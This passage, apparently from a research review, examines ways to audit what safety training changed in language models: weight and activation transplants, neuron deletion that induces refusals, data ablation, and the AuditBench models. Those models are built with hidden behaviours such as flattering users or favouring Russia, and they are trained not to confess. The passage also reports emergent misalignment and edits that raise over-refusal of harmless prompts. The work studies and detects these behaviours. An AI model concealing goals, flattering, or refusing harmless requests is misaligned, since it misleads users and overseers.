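The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. All six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts, chose layers 8–11 first. But in two of them, that block tied on refusals and was chosen on a secondary criterion. In one of those two, no single block produced any refusals. In the larger test, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals and the next-best block produced 11.

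The blocks' effects weren't additive either. Six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, and all seven produced 61. That difference is small, but adding a block reduced refusals at some point in five of the six earlier searches, in one case from 24 out of 30 to 19. An auditor therefore can't assume that a block's effect on its own equals its contribution to the finished model.

Two details of the design make small counts hard to interpret. The models chose their words partly at random, so a base model that answered a prompt during filtering might refuse it on another run. Rerunning the unmodified base model would show how many refusals to expect by chance. Second, Zong and colleagues describe the aligned model in their second pair as fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. If the model receiving the weights was the plain pre-trained version, the transplanted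 weights included changes from ordinary instruction tuning as well as safety training.

A transplant shows that the copied weights are enough to produce some refusals. Putting the base model's weights back into the aligned model would test whether they are also necessary. Neither experiment measures the effect of the word "kill" unless the auditor repeats the "kill" and "stop" questions on the hybrid model. If copying the MLP weights cut that effect from 30 points to 12, those weights would be enough to produce 18 points of the 20-point change.

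Auditors can copy activity instead of weights, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did with their medical-advice model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) copies activity between a base model and a preference-trained one, one layer at a time, and measures how far each swap shifts the model's preference between a good and a bad response. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that such a test finds where information takes effect while the model runs, which may not be where training stored it. If training altered only layer 5, copying the activity in layer 20 could transfer the new behaviour, but copying layer 20's weights would transfer nothing.

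Copied activity can also put the receiving model in a state it never reaches by itself, or activate pathways it doesn't normally use. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) repeats this warning from earlier work and uses a comparison that suits an audit. It places the same trained late layers after the base model's early layers and after the trained model's early layers. If the late layers work only with the trained early layers, neither set of layers explains the change alone.

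These tests can reject a plausible explanation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a model that fine-tuning made more accurate. Copying the fine-tuned model's activity in one hypothesised set of directions, called Fourier planes, into the base model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. The first result is more informative, because copying enough of the difference between the models will eventually reproduce the fine-tuned model.

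### Testing a ranking by deletion

Attribution can also rank a network's own parts, and we can check the ranking directly by deleting parts. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked neuron rows, where each row is the set of weights that produces one output number in a layer. They deleted rows by setting their weights to zero, without further training. If a ranking is good, deleting the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm.

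The table shows the results of deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of rows in Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The unedited model's perplexity was 10.6. Rank stability is the correlation between rankings computed from 8 text samples and those computed from 128.

| Ranking method | Rank stability | Perplexity after deletion |
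|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weight size × input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| LRP and Integrated Gradients combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |

Ranking rows by mean activation gave almost the same order every time, but it ranked rows the model needed as dispensable. Deleting them made the model predict text worse than guessing uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. A stable Δφ can be wrong in the same way, and repeating the calculation on more prompts wouldn't reveal the error. The attribution methods did far better, but even with the best ranking, deletion made perplexity about six times worse.

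To find rows connected with refusal, Eswar and colleagues then scored each row's contribution to the gap between the logits of refusal openings and helpful openings, and compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. They deleted the rows that most favoured answering the harmful prompts, but kept rows that mattered for language in general. When they scored rows with LRP or Integrated Gradients, the edited Llama model refused 82 to 95% of prompts about hate and crime, and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones.

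Three control versions for each subject tested whether the particular rows mattered. Each control deleted as many rows from each layer as the attribution-guided version did, but the rows were chosen at random. This rules out the possibility that attribution had merely found the right layers.

| Subject | Rows deleted | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
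| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The control is well designed, and LRP beat every random version on every subject. For hate, however, the unedited model already refused 48.8% of the prompts. Deleting random rows lowered that rate, so LRP's gain is smaller over the unedited model (about 33 points) than over the random versions (54 points). The medical and legal results are less useful because deleting 10% of the rows damaged the model so badly that its score on a maths test fell to about zero.

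The edits were also less selective than they appeared on the matched prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, they raised the refusal rate from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The Python question is much more like those prompts than like an ordinary harmless one.

LRP and Integrated Gradients identified largely different rows. When Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% from each method, only 3 to 6% of the rows in the two lists combined appeared in both. Deleting either set still produced refusals. Two auditors using different methods could therefore have reported almost entirely different rows as the mechanism of refusal, on equally good evidence. Because each set was sufficient to produce the behaviour, Eswar and colleagues do not claim that either is necessary.

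The better method also depended on the model. Integrated Gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each method did better in half of the comparisons.

These rankings each describe a single model, so they don't test Δφ. Rows whose deletion causes refusals aren't necessarily the rows that safety training changed. An auditor with both models could adapt the experiment by finding the rows whose scores changed most, restoring their base weights in the aligned model, and measuring refusals. As a control, the auditor could restore the same number of random rows in each layer.

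### Retraining without the suspected cause

Prompt edits and transplants are done on finished models, so finding out what in the training data caused a change requires altering the data and training again. *DATE-LM* (2025) tests methods that trace a model's behaviour to training examples. It plants false facts in the data, such as replacing Italy with Canada, then removes the ten examples each method ranks highest for each planted fact and retrains. If the ranking is right, the retrained model should repeat the false fact less often. Removing the examples picked by the tracing methods reduced this repetition more than removing those picked by simpler baselines.

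Training examples can be reweighted or rewritten as well as removed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tries each change on the same 1,600 of 64,000 examples, deleting them, doubling their weight in training, or rewriting their responses as refusals or as compliant answers. Deletion tests whether the examples matter as they stand, while rewriting tests what the model would have learned from different responses to the same requests.

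Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, worked with single tokens. They studied emergent misalignment in a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. For each token $y_i$ in the training responses, they calculated how much the update $\Delta\theta$ had raised its log-probability:

$$s_i = \log p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y_i) - \log p_{\theta}(y_i)$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the question and the earlier part of the response. Unlike Δφ, which concerns text a user has typed, the score concerns text the model learned to write. A high score for "safe" in a training response means that fine-tuning made the word more likely there, but "safe" in a prompt may not have gained influence on the reply.

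Masud and Parvez then trained a fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same responses, but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. The model still read those tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. They trained another copy with a random 40% left out instead. They repeated the procedure with Qwen models, asked every model eight non-medical questions 100 times each, and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

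| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% left out | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% left out | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Misalignment fell about 23-fold in Llama and 36-fold in Qwen. These ratios are imprecise because they rest on three misaligned answers out of 800 for Llama and one for Qwen, and on a single training run per condition. The difference from the random mask is still large.

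The meaning of the contrast is less certain. The random mask removed the same number of tokens but much less of what the model would have learned. In Llama, the top 10% of tokens accounted for half of the total positive score, so the top 40% must have accounted for at least two thirds. High-scoring tokens also tended to surprise the original model. A control that removed equally surprising tokens would show whether the attribution scores add anything beyond surprise, and Masud and Parvez list it as future work.

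They suggest that the harm comes from unwarranted certainty, because words like "completely" and "perfectly" were over-represented among the highest-scoring tokens while medical terms were under-represented. In Qwen, word rarity largely explained this pattern. Words expressing certainty also made up only about 5% of the response tokens, so they were at most about an eighth of what the mask removed. Masking only those words would test the idea directly.

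For the chatbot, the equivalent experiment would repeat the safety training without the examples that contain "kill", and compare the result with a run that leaves out a similar set of other examples. If the word's influence still fell by the same amount, the model must have learned the change from other examples. The auditor would need to train each version with several seeds, so this test takes far more compute than the others.

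### Models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built language models that researchers could use to test whether attribution finds a known change. They fine-tuned each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models.

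An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, ending each run with up to ten guesses about the model's behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

None of the 13 sets included feature attribution. The closest tool listed the most active SAE latents on 50 general prompts, and it helped little overall. In one case, it did help: the agent detected a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But the tool ranked latents by activity, so its weak overall result is little evidence for or against latent attribution.

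Later work on these models hasn't filled the gap. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares fine-tuned models with their originals, but it uses their weights and output probabilities. Its weight-based method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on documents, but only about as well as the baseline on models trained on conversations. A LessWrong post, *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b*, measures the effect of removing words one at a time from machine-written descriptions of the models' internal activity, rather than from prompts.

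The closest test of attribution in a two-model audit used image classifiers. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained a clean network and a compromised one that behaved almost identically on harmless data, and another team tried to tell them apart. The second team's tools included Integrated Gradients, but adversarial attacks, which search for input changes that alter a network's answer, stood out. With hints, the team used them to identify the compromised network every time.

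AuditBench would suit a test of Δφ on prompts. One of its models is trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. On a prompt where the user mentions working at Anthropic, training should have increased the influence of the company's name on praise. Models trained in the same way to have other behaviours could supply the control differences, except for any that also flatter users. Even if all 13 other models served as controls, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/14, or about 0.07, so the test would have to combine several versions of the model or several behaviours. It would also need behaviours with a recognisable trigger, because in a model that flatters everyone there is no particular word for attribution to identify.

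Before testing attribution on a model, researchers also need to check that it shows the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the original Qwen3-14B, using criteria set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its lead over the original had to exceed 20 points. Seven of the 13 passed. If attribution found nothing in one of the other six, the reason might be that training had not reliably instilled the behaviour.
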